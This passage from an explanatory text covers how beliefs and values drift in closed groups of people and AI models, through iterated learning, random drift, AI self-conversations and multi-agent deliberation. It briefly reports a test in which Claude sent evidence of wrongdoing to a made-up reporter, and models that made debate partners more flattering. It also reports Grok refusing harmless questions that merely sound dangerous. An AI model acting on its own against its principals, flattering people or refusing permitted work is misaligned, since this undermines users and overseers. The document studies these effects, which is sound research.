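because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. Once the chain has reached the prior, it therefore stays there. A standard theorem about random processes adds that it will get there from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. The first learner's evidence enters the chain once, while the prior enters again in every generation.

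For example, suppose a community of traders closes its borders. Its founders know from experience that outsiders keep 80% of their promises. Each later generation hears ten stories about outsiders from the one before, forms a view, and makes up ten new stories to match it. Everyone has the same prior, a Beta(2,8) distribution. This is equivalent to having already seen ten promises, of which outsiders kept two, so its mean is 0.2. If one generation believes that outsiders keep a share q of their promises, the next will on average believe

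(2 + 10q) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.1 + q/2

Starting from 0.8, the expected belief falls to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275, its distance from 0.2 halving each generation. Better records would slow this process. If each generation told 90 stories instead of ten, the distance would shrink by only a tenth per generation, but the belief would still end up at 0.2.

These figures are averages over many such communities. Any one community's belief keeps fluctuating, and after many generations the beliefs of separate communities are spread around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Each learner makes a sensible guess about the view behind the ten stories, but it is a mistake to treat that view as new evidence about outsiders, because it already includes the built-in leaning of every earlier storyteller.

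The theorem does not hold if there are hypotheses that learners always pass on perfectly. For example, if a community copies a fixed text without error, the text it ends up with depends on the one it started with.

### Choosing the likeliest view

The outcome changes if learners always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of choosing at random. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain then ends up roughly near the peak of the prior, and that the data passed between generations also affect the result. A Beta(2,8) distribution peaks at 0.125. In the trading community, the next generation's expected belief is now (1 + 10q) ÷ 18, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.24, and eventually settles at 0.125 instead of 0.2.

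That difference is small, but it can be large when learners have only two hypotheses. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, people learn one of two languages from a single utterance. Suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and learners slightly favour the first language, with a prior probability of 60%. If learners choose at random from their posterior, 60% of later generations will speak the first language. If they always choose the likelier language, about 95% will, because half of all utterances fit both languages equally well, and after each of these the learner picks the favourite. A prior of 51% or 90% would also lead to 95%, so the share of speakers can greatly overstate how strongly learners favour the language.

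### Chains of students

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, tested iterated learning with ten chains of five students. Each student saw six unfamiliar objects ten times each, and each object had two made-up names that appeared in different proportions. The student then chose a name for each object ten times, and the next student in the chain learned from those choices.

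Thirty other students did the task outside the chains, and on average they roughly reproduced the proportions they had seen. When the rarer name had appeared three times out of ten, they used it 3.6 times. In the chains, however, a leaning towards consistency that was hard to see in one round of learning left every object with only one name by the fourth generation.

Another fifty people, arranged in ten chains, each watched ten coin flips and predicted the next ten. Each person's predictions became the flips that the next person in the chain saw. At the start of each chain, nine of the ten flips landed the same way, because the experimenter secretly switched to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. Nine chains moved back towards an even split. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails, and the people who followed, having seen only tails, may have decided that the coin was biased.

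The coin experiment tests the theory better than the naming experiment, because it was clear beforehand what people expect of a coin. In the naming experiment, Reali and Griffiths inferred people's leaning from the same chains it was supposed to explain. Names and coins also differ greatly from moral beliefs, which people usually defend with reasons.

### Learners who start with different leanings

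Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners have the same prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of learners with different priors. Half had a weak prior, worth three examples, that favoured following a grammatical rule 67% of the time. The other half had a strong prior, worth eleven examples, that favoured following it 9% of the time. These priors average 38%, but the chain settled at 27%.

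The reason is that stubborn learners adjust less to what they hear. A learner whose leaning is worth K examples, and who hears ten more, gives the leaning a weight of K ÷ (K + 10). That is 0.23 for the learners with the weak leaning and 0.52 for those with the strong one, and the chain settles at the weighted average:

(0.23 × 0.67 + 0.52 × 0.09) ÷ (0.23 + 0.52) ≈ 0.27

A small minority can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference and 5% were almost certain that the rule always applies. The chain ended up following the rule nearly 80% of the time, although the learners' average leaning toward it was only about 52%. When learners always picked the most likely hypothesis, almost everyone followed the rule by the hundredth generation.

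A chain of learners who share the same prior can settle away from it if they misjudge where their evidence comes from. Navarro and colleagues imagine twelve jurors who vote by passing round a notepad, where each can read the previous vote from the dents in the paper. All have heard the same trial, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff should win. But they treat the previous vote as separate evidence that is 90% reliable, so in effect they count the same trial twice. After a vote for the plaintiff, a juror's confidence in the plaintiff rises to 93%, and after a vote for the defendant it falls to 14%. In a long chain, 67% of votes would go to the plaintiff. About a third of juries of twelve would be unanimous, compared with about 0.2% if the jurors could not see each other's votes.

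### Adding evidence from outside

Now suppose that each generation of the trading community also sees m real dealings with outsiders, who keep their promises 80% of the time, and gives these the same weight as the stories. The next generation's expected belief is

(2 + 10q + 0.8m) ÷ (20 + m)

The belief stops changing when this equals q, which gives

q = (2 + 0.8m) ÷ (10 + m)

The community's belief settles at 0.5 with ten dealings per generation and at 0.74 with 90. Outside evidence therefore keeps the belief from falling to 0.2, but it stays below the true value as long as the prior is wrong.

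This formula does not include the number of inherited stories, so even after centuries of storytelling, the community ends up with the same beliefs as one person who has seen m dealings and heard no stories. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) reports that Beppu and Griffiths found the same in 2009, both in theory and in an experiment. When people passed on only examples, which the next person could not tell apart from observations of the world, the last person in a chain did no better than someone working alone.

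Knowledge does accumulate if people pass on their full beliefs, including how much evidence they have for each. After t generations, the community's expected belief would then be (2 + 0.8mt) ÷ (10 + mt). With ten dealings per generation (m = 10), it would reach about 0.75 after ten generations and keep rising towards 0.8.

People usually pass on something in between, such as a conclusion without the evidence for it. Whalen and colleagues tested this with 927 people, who had to work out which of eight blocks belonged to a made-up category. Each person saw a machine test two, four or six of the blocks and also received the previous person's complete answer. These conclusions were more useful than undifferentiated examples. Errors fell over the first few generations, but in most conditions the improvement levelled off before people had fully learned the category.

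### Views that disappear by chance

Random drift can happen even when members have no bias toward any view. Suppose a group has N members, each with one view on some question. In every generation, N new members replace the old ones, and each copies the view of an old member picked at random. Population geneticists use this process, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe genes that neither help nor harm an organism.

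A group's variety, H, can be measured as the chance that two of its members hold different views. Two new members copy the same person with probability 1/N, and then they must agree. Otherwise they copy two different people, who disagree with probability H. So in each generation

new H = (1 − 1/N) × old H

After ten generations a group of six keeps (5/6)^10, or about 16%, of its original variety, while a group of 1,000 keeps about 99%. The smaller group loses half its variety in about four generations and the larger one in about 700.

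Rare views are the most likely to disappear. In a group of thirty, a view with one supporter has a chance of (29/30)^30, or 36%, of disappearing in the next generation. With three supporters the chance is 4%, and with ten it is about one in 200,000. A lone dissenter's view is therefore at risk even if nobody dislikes it or pressures the dissenter.

Drift has no preferred direction. If 30% of a group hold a view, the expected share stays at 30% in every later generation. Eventually everyone in the group agrees, so the view must spread to everyone in 30% of such groups and die out in the other 70%. Groups that started out identical therefore end up unanimous on different sides. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that the same holds for a simple program that repeatedly generates text from its own earlier text. The expected frequency of a word stays constant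 while chance fluctuations build up, and the rarest words are the most likely to be lost.

Drift alone is a poor explanation for Reali and Griffiths's results. With ten examples per generation, faithful copying should leave 0.9^4, or about 66%, of the original variety after four generations, but none was left in the naming chains. Drift also doesn't explain why nine of ten coin chains moved towards the middle.

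The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to be copied, that nobody thinks of a new view, and that no view is more attractive than another. A "generation" is a complete round of replacement or recopying. The 16% figure is not a forecast for a crew of six on a long mission, because its members arrive with settled views and may hardly copy each other at all.

### How many newcomers keep groups alike

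Contact between groups limits how far drift can separate them. In the island model, many groups of N people each lose variety by drift, but in every generation a share of each group's members, here called m, arrives from other groups. Separation, F, is 0 if all the groups have the same mix of views and 1 if each group is unanimous but they disagree with each other.

F is also the chance that two members of one group got their view from the same source within it. For that, both must have grown up in the group, which has probability (1 − m)^2. They must then have copied either the same person or two people whose own views had a common source:

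F = (1 − m)^2 × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) F]

If m is small and N is large, the solution is approximately

F = 1 ÷ (1 + 2Nm)

Nm is the number of newcomers per generation. One newcomer gives a separation of about 0.33, and ten give about 0.05. A group of 1,000 needs no more newcomers than a group of 50 to keep separation at the same level, because the larger group dilutes its newcomers more but also drifts more slowly.

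Yeaman, Bshary and Lehmann adapted this model to animal traditions in *The effect of innovation and sex-specific migration on neutral cultural differentiation*. People who invent views for themselves make groups more alike by adding variety within each one, while a member whom many others copy makes groups more different. In their equation, the term 1/N becomes the chance that two people copy the same person. If half of a group of 1,000 copy one leader and the rest copy at random, that chance is about a quarter, as if the group had only four members. With one newcomer per generation, separation is then 0.99, compared with 0.33 when everyone copies at random, so a few newcomers do little to keep such a group similar to others.

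*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI models that learn from an earlier model's output. Training samples take the place of the group's members, and verified real data take the place of newcomers. One real sample per generation preserves about two thirds of the variety in the real data, and ten preserve about 95%, however much AI output the model also learns from.

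An average like this can hide the loss of rare material. Something that appears in one of every 10,000 real samples has only about a 63% chance of turning up in a generation that includes 10,000 real samples. Similarly, a closed community that admits ten newcomers per generation might keep nearly all its variety on common questions and still lose a view that one outsider in 10,000 holds.

### Telling the two processes apart

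The models predict different combinations of the three signs of drift:

| | Common shift | Scatter | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated learning | Yes, towards the shared leaning | Some, as wide as the prior | Not covered, with one learner per generation |
| Random drift | No | Yes, until each group is unanimous | Yes, fastest in small groups |
| Random drift with newcomers | No | Limited by the number of newcomers | Limited by the number of newcomers |

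An experimenter who can run many copies of a group could tell iterated learning from random drift by starting the copies with different beliefs. If some trading communities began with a belief of 0.8 and others with 0.1, iterated learning would bring each set's average to 0.2. Random drift would leave the averages at 0.8 and 0.1, even as individual groups became unanimous.

A shared prior can also scatter the chains. If it favours both extremes over the middle, about half the chains may end near each extreme. A shared prior and random drift can also act together. Reali and Griffiths show that if each learner adopts the average of the posterior, iterated learning is mathematically the same as random drift with mutation, in which the prior determines the mutations. The weaker the prior, the more chance moves the chains away from its mean.

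Neither model implies that a group ends up with bad beliefs or values. If outsiders kept only 20% of their promises and the founders had been lucky, the trading community's beliefs would become more accurate with every generation. Drift is as likely to remove a foolish view as a wise one, and for a harmless convention, such as which hand to greet people with, it may not matter which option the group settles on. A change in values through either process would still count as value drift, even if it was an improvement, because nobody had found a better reason for the new value.

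### Whether AI models fit the assumptions

An important condition of iterated learning is that all learners have the same built-in leaning, and copies of one AI model meet this condition better than people do. Researchers have used the theorem to measure that leaning. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* applies the method to language models, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) lists causal strength, proportions and everyday quantities among the subjects studied this way.

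It is less certain that the models learn as the theorem requires. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) itself states that neural networks, such as language models, remain far from ideal Bayesian learners. This may not matter much, because similar dynamics have appeared in learners that do not follow Bayes' rule, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). Imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction seems to be enough to produce them.

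How a model chooses its answer may matter more. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* distinguishes models that sample from their beliefs from models that decide deterministically. A chain of deterministic models need not settle at the prior. It could turn a slight preference into a nearly universal one, as with the two languages.

Gilestro measured how far real neural networks depart from pure drift. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. A network that generates images concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Self-training usually also has a judge that keeps some outputs and discards others, which iterated learning and random drift both lack.

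## AI models in conversation with copies of themselves

Two copies of one AI model writing only to each other are about the purest closed loop researchers can study. An experimenter can also repeat their conversation hundreds of times, which isn't possible with an isolated human group such as an Antarctic crew.

### The spiritual bliss attractor

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of its Claude Opus 4 model, when free to talk about whatever they liked, soon turned to consciousness, then thanked each other at length, and ended with spiritual or almost wordless messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that it appeared in more than 90% of these conversations, while *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives a figure of about 100%.

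Anthropic's researchers had not expected conversations between copies of a model to turn to bliss. In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish recall finding this in experiments with other purposes. Fish had designed his conversations to lead the models as little as possible, yet all the conversations followed much the same course. Bowman had tried to provoke the doom-laden prophecies that people had posted online from their own AI-to-AI conversations, and got almost none. A prompt could steer the copies away from bliss, but if they merely started on another subject, they tended to finish with it, express gratitude for the discussion, and turn to bliss anyway.

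### What later Claude models do

Opus 4 is now several generations old, and its successors behave differently. In April 2026 Anthropic compared them in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. Each model had 200 conversations with itself. Each conversation was 30 turns long and began with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

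| Model | Most common topic | Frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32% of conversations) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The bliss ending no longer appeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. Average emoji use fell from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

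In one example, two copies of Mythos Preview discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, wrote a sonnet together, and then kept exchanging handshake emoji and final goodbyes. The set-up may partly explain endings like this, because the conversation lasted 30 turns whether or not the copies had anything left to discuss. Two people who had to keep talking after saying goodbye might also repeat themselves.

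The topic also seems to have stayed fairly similar, although the tone changed from celebration to doubt. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's. But Mythos Preview usually opened by asking what the other copy's experience was like and doubting its own, which many people would call a conversation about consciousness.

Newer figures are scarce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has no section on self-conversation, and neither do its cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September). Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, says Anthropic repeated its original experiment on models up to Fable 5.1, but argues that it misses much of the behaviour because it uses only one setting.

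In Korpman's tests, Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behaviour in only 5% of conversations between two copies, but in 98% of monologues by a single copy. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 also became more spiritual when writing alone. In later models the behaviour became rarer in monologues too, falling to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, although other kinds of monologue could still produce it.

In at least one model, the pattern was far more common without a conversation partner. This counts against the idea that solitude protects a mind from drift. A model writing alone is still in a closed loop, because it keeps reading what it has already written. The finding matters for schemes like Christiano's, where one simulated person deliberates alone.

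### How a slight leaning could grow

The best-known explanation comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). In his account, Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, curious and open-minded, and the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". Claude would then lean slightly towards talk of consciousness and bliss, too slightly to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics. When two copies talk, each reply strengthens the theme a little, and after enough rounds they discuss little else.

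A simple formula shows how much can depend on the loop. Suppose spiritual themes make up a share x of one message. The next message keeps a fraction b of that share and adds a small amount a of its own:

next x = a + b × x

The share of spiritual content in a long conversation settles at a ÷ (1 − b), where a is the share in a single answer to a neutral question and b is the fraction of the last message's share that each copy carries over. If a is 2% and b is 0.5, the share settles at 4%, which nobody would notice. If b is 0.95, it reaches 31% after 30 messages and eventually settles at 40%, even though the leaning in a single answer is just as slight. A task to work on, or a human with other interests, would reduce b.

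Image generators provide a similar example. People asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce the result, and repeated this many times. Each copy was slightly inexact, and the people in them gradually turned into grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suggests that the model had a slight tendency to add ethnic diversity, almost imperceptible in any one picture.

This explanation works less well for the order of events. If each copy amplifies what it has just read, the excitement should keep growing. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, pointed out that the conversation calmed down instead. Bowman and Fish describe conversations that move from ordinary discussion of consciousness to wild speculation, then manic joy, and finally near silence, with many empty turns and perhaps a single candle emoji. Fish noted that the philosophical discussion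 could just as easily have kept getting deeper.

Perhaps different tendencies dominate at different stages of the conversation. The copies may discuss consciousness until they run out of things to say, then thank each other, then shorten their messages. This would also explain why later models still end conversations with single emoji or repeated goodbyes, even though they no longer discuss spiritual themes.

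Fish was also surprised that one theme dominated so completely, and wondered whether it was only slightly stronger than many others. A slight advantage could be enough to produce this dominance. If two themes start out equally prominent, and one grows by 10% with each message while the other grows by 5%, the first will be about sixteen times as prominent as the second after 60 messages.

A rival explanation is that the situation suggests the topic. In *The Void*, a 2025 essay that Bowman and Fish discuss, the blogger Nostalgebraist argues that training never fully defined the character of an AI assistant, so models fill the gap with patterns from human writing. Two AIs meeting with no humans present is a familiar scene in science fiction, and they might be expected to discuss consciousness. The transcripts support this explanation for how the conversations begin. In Anthropic's example, Opus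 4 asks about the other copy's consciousness in its first message, before anything could have accumulated. But the presence of two AIs can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 wrote about spiritual matters most reliably when it had no other AI to talk to.

### Different models end in different places

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in conversations that had a topic. They had models from several companies debate 20 controversial questions for 20 turns. When a model debated itself, one copy supported a proposal and the other opposed it. They used a program to convert each message into 384 numbers, with similar messages getting similar numbers, and then subtracted the average for each topic. The resulting numbers depended more on how a model argued than on what it was arguing about.

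All the conversations started in roughly the same region, and then each model moved towards a region of its own. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with different random numbers, the debates returned to similar regions. The models also separated when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the instruction to take sides did not create the pattern.

Ko and Geiping scored how separate these regions were. They took the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the most similar other model, then divided it by the average squared distance of the model's own final messages from their centre. They treat a score above 1 as a sign that a region is distinct. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

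This score can never be below 1. If two models both end at positions 1 and 3 on a line, each model's endings are centred on 2, and their average squared distance from that centre is 1. The four distances between one model's endings and the other's are 0, 2, 2 and 0, and their squares average 2. The score is therefore 2, even though the two models end in the same places. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The regions may still be distinct, but better evidence is that the models moved apart from a common start and returned to similar places when the debates were repeated.

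If the regions are real, copies of one model shift in a similar way, with fairly little variation between conversations, so agreement among a hundred self-conversations would be very weak evidence against drift. Comparing models from different developers would be a better test, though it could still miss a leaning they all share.

When two different models debated, each usually ended up somewhere between its own usual position and its partner's. On a scale where 0 is the position a model reaches with its own copy and 1 is its partner's usual position, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners started doing the same. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and some other models made their partners more flattering.

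As well as compromising between two styles, the models moved away from the line between their two regions, by about 0.8 of the distance between those regions. Some of this must be ordinary variation between conversations. The rest would be movement that averaging the two styles can't produce.

The models' opinions changed less predictably than their style. After every turn, each model rated its stance on a scale from 1 to 5. In neutral discussions, Grok 4.1 settled on the supportive side and Claude Haiku slightly below the midpoint. The copies did not keep pushing each other to greater extremes, whereas people who lean the same way often do. The argument explanation of group polarization may account for this, because two copies of one model can draw on the same arguments and have few new ones to offer each other. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to become more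 neutral, while Grok stayed strongly supportive.

### Agents with nothing to do

The self-conversations that Anthropic studied had little direction. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, instead studied agents, which are models that can use tools over many steps. Each agent could save notes and read them later, and its last message in one cycle became its starting point in the next. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, and ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run.

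In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find their way, devised an algorithm in which ants also leave trails that repel other ants, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, but found four bugs by working through the code. In four other runs, agents experimented on themselves. One running Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, agents developed philosophical theories about their own nature.

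The agents worked on projects in all six runs of o3 and GPT-5, and turned to philosophy in all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1. Grok 4 did something different each time. Three runs per model are too few to establish a consistent tendency, especially because Szeider used settings that make a model vary its wording very little. The runs show that a loop with no task can continue for ten cycles without collapsing into repetition, perhaps because these agents had notes and plans to return to.

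A human operator replied whenever an agent wrote, so the agents had some outside input. The operator told the Gemini agent that its purpose was free exploration and later gave it examples of "emergence", the topic it had chosen. The models that introspected most often also wrote to the operator most. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3 messages per run and Opus 4.1 averaged 7.7, compared with 0.7 for o3. The replies may have encouraged introspection, or introspective agents may have had more questions.

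### Beliefs before and after sixty messages

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) is the most direct test of whether self-conversation changes a model's professed beliefs. Six models from six developers each had five open-ended conversations with themselves. Each conversation was 60 messages long and opened with "Hello!". The researchers then placed the finished transcript before a series of survey questions and compared the model's answers with those it gave without a transcript.

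One survey measures how good, safe, enticing and alive respondents think the world is. Without a conversation beforehand, models rated the world lower on all four scales than a sample of 5,171 people did. The low ratings may come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. A version of Llama 3.1 70B from before that training gave answers within the human range on three of the scales, and the finished assistant scored lower on all three. After talking to copies of themselves, the six models gave higher ratings on every scale, closer to those people gave.

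The other survey has 42 questions on topics like morality, free will and the nature of reality. After the conversations, models agreed more with moral relativism, the relativity of truth, determinism and the idea that nature is conscious, and less with mechanistic explanations. The opening instructions alone changed fewer answers than the full conversation.

Several models from different companies moved in the same direction, so this looks like a common shift. It is compatible with what Ko and Geiping found, because models can move in the same direction and still end up with different positions. But the evidence is limited, because the models share much of their training data and each took the second survey after only one conversation. The surveys also don't show whether the copies found good arguments for relativism or drifted into a style in which relativism sounds natural.

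Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found the spiritual bliss attractor in models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the attractor vanished with the 4.5 generation. Different definitions probably explain part of this. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had an AI judge sort the conversations into six phases and counted the last two as bliss. One of those two, "symbolic compression", could include the emoji-only exchanges that Anthropic counts separately.

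They conclude that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue and not from any particular model. That seems too strong, since Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it under the same conditions.

Five of the models also responded more safely to dangerous requests after the conversations. The researchers tested the models with 300 harmful prompts on subjects such as chemistry, biology and pharmacy. Without a conversation, those five gave safe responses to between 36% and 72% of the prompts. The improvement was large for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, modest for Grok and tiny for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already gave safe responses to almost all the prompts without a conversation.

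A model could achieve this by refusing everything, so the researchers also tried harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these than before, but Grok refused about six times as many.

Safe responses increased most after conversations that ended in bliss, but those conversations came mainly from different models than the others, which may explain the difference. In another test, two copies of DeepSeek discussed arithmetic, and afterward DeepSeek again helped with fewer harmful requests. Spiritual talk may therefore have had little to do with the improvement. A long, calm conversation about almost anything might be enough, at least for DeepSeek.

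This is the strongest evidence so far that drift can be systematic without being harmful, but it covers only one kind of harm. People might ask an AI system to reflect for a long time on what they ought to value. If free conversation reliably makes the system more relativist, whatever arguments it considers, its conclusions will be biased, even if it still refuses every request for help with a chemical weapon.

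### Changed talk and changed values

A model that writes about cosmic unity for thirty messages has not necessarily changed its values. Lopez-Sola and colleagues count a model as believing something if treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Values can be defined the same way. If a model has come to value forgiveness, it should recommend forgiveness to users, act on that value when it has tools, and do so however the question is worded.

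By this standard, the spiritual talk shows very little. The survey answers show somewhat more, but the model gives them with its own long conversation still in context, so it may just be continuing in the same style. Changed responses to harmful requests are closer to changed conduct, but DeepSeek's responses also changed after arithmetic, which is hard to describe as a change of moral outlook.

Two sides of a debate can also become similar in style without moving closer in opinion. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok's messages supporting a proposal and its messages opposing it became similar in style, but its stated positions in the two roles stayed far apart. Someone who looked only at style might have concluded that the two sides were coming to agree.

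Models may also play along with a strange situation. Bowman describes a test in which Claude found evidence of serious wrongdoing and sent it to an obviously made-up email address for an "investigative reporter". Claude should know enough to realize that this would not work, so Bowman took it as a sign of role-play. Two copies of an AI left alone together with permission to do anything are in an equally strange situation. Anthropic is unsure whether the differences between its models are personalities in any meaningful sense or stylistic habits from training.

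A more convincing test would give the model ordinary work after the conversation where the supposed new values would make a difference, such as dividing a budget between an animal shelter and a road repair. Researchers could compare its decisions with those of a copy that had discussed arithmetic for the same number of messages. As Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest, researchers could also look inside the model for patterns of activity that correspond to a belief and check whether these patterns affect its behaviour elsewhere.

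It is also unclear whether any of these changes can outlast the conversation. Deleting the transcript undoes them, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran all their tests with the transcript in place. They leave the question to future work.

The states that models reach in these conversations could outlast them in at least two ways. First, an agent can save its conclusions and read them again later. Szeider's Opus 4.1 agents had an average of about 32 stored notes after ten cycles, and a copy that starts from those notes starts with the earlier agent's conclusions. Second, the conversations could affect training. Bowman thinks that published descriptions of Claude behaving badly make later models more likely to behave that way, and accounts of spiritual bliss could presumably have a similar effect. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose deliberately training a model to keep the state it reaches after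 a long conversation.

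## Groups of AI agents that deliberate

Developers often have several AI agents discuss a problem, hoping that they will correct each other's mistakes. The agents may all be copies of one model, as in self-conversation, but they usually have a question to settle and may start with different facts, opinions or jobs. Researchers have tested such groups for most of the effects that psychologists found in human groups, and the results vary widely between models.

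### Moving past every first opinion

Some groups of AI agents end up with opinions outside the range of their members' first opinions, which averaging alone cannot cause. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, ran 90 discussions in which three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for the most likely diseases, then revised them five times, each time after reading its own last answer and one neighbour's. In one discussion, all three agents initially gave the correct diagnosis, COVID, a probability of about 0.60, and this rose to 0.93.

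Pokharel and Dantu explain this by a built-in leaning that does not show in an agent's first answer but keeps pulling on the later ones. Write x_i(k) for the probability that agent i gives a disease after k rounds, x_j(k) for its neighbour's probability, and b_i for the leaning. Then

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + α [x_j(k) − x_i(k)] + β_i [b_i − x_i(k)]

Here α is the strength of the pull towards the neighbour and β_i the strength of the pull towards the leaning. If β_i is zero, only averaging remains. If b_i equals the agent's first opinion, the formula becomes a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule.

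Suppose all three agents start at 0.60, each has a leaning of 0.95, and β is 0.34, about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated. The agents agree with each other, so the pull towards the neighbour is zero. But each round closes 34% of the remaining distance to 0.95, so the group moves to 0.72, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91. If the agents had different leanings, the group would settle within the range of those leanings, which could be far from anything its members said at first.

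Pokharel and Dantu tested the rule by fitting it to two discussions of a case and using it to predict the changes in a third. In the table, a fit of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a fit of 0 means the rule did no better than always predicting the average change.

| Model | Fit with a leaning | Best fit without one | Runs that passed the starting range by over 0.10 | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
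| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.05 | 77% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 23% | 57% |
| gpt-oss 20B | −0.94 | 0.13 | 27% | 57% |

The leaning predicts unseen discussions fairly well for Llama. The evidence for Qwen is weak, since the rule with a leaning predicted best in seven of the ten cases but was no better on average. For gpt-oss, including the leaning made the predictions much worse. Some runs may also have passed the starting range through ordinary fluctuation, because a run counted if any of the three agents went above the range in any of the five rounds, which gave each run fifteen chances.

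Pokharel and Dantu counted only rises in the probability of the correct disease, so all of this movement was towards the correct answer. This does not mean the discussions were good at finding it, since Llama's groups moved the most but were right the least often. Groups move towards a built-in leaning whether or not it is correct.

Another possible explanation is that an agent may treat its neighbour's agreement as independent confirmation, although the neighbour is a copy of the same model looking at the same symptoms. Three agents at 0.60 would then raise each other's probabilities even if they had no fixed leaning towards certainty. Someone fitting a rule to their answers could easily mistake this effect for such a leaning. Having an agent revise its answer five times with no neighbour would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a leaning should still raise the probability.

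### Whether AI groups polarize

In 2024, AI agents seemed likely to polarize much as people do. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) describes an experiment in which 100 copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 discussed whether AI should have human rights. The agents started evenly spread across a scale of stances from −2 to 2. In every round, each agent heard from five others and updated its opinion. In the more closed setting, an agent at 1 was about fifteen times as likely to hear from an agent at 2 as from one at −2, compared with about three times as likely in the more open setting.

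After ten rounds in the closed setting, 55 of the 100 GPT-4 agents were firmly against rights and the other 45 were firmly in favour. In the open setting, 99 ended up firmly against. Averaging alone could produce these results, because some agents held extreme views from the start and Ohagi's program kept directing the moderates to them.

Ohagi's results also suggest that GPT-3.5 has a built-in leaning that depends on language. In a second discussion, about whether students with a master's degree should go on to a doctorate, GPT-3.5 agents mostly favoured the doctorate when the discussion was in English, but every agent ended up neutral when it was in Japanese.

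In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested six models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for twenty rounds and filled in the same six-question survey after each round. No group polarized when it started from a neutral position.

When agents in a group held firm opposing positions, the outcome depended on the model. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate camps, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Opus 5's agents largely gave up their positions, and only 60% finished on the side they started on. When agents answered the survey twenty times without discussion, all of them stayed on their side, so the discussion caused the shifts.

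The same comparison gave a very different result for a panel with mixed views. The spread of opinion among Claude Opus 5's agents fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it, so the agents apparently drifted back towards the model's own view just by answering repeatedly. Among GPT-4.1's agents, the spread rose to 0.60 without discussion, but discussion kept it to 0.34. A study without such a comparison could easily mistake a model's built-in leaning for the influence of the group, or miss that influence altogether.

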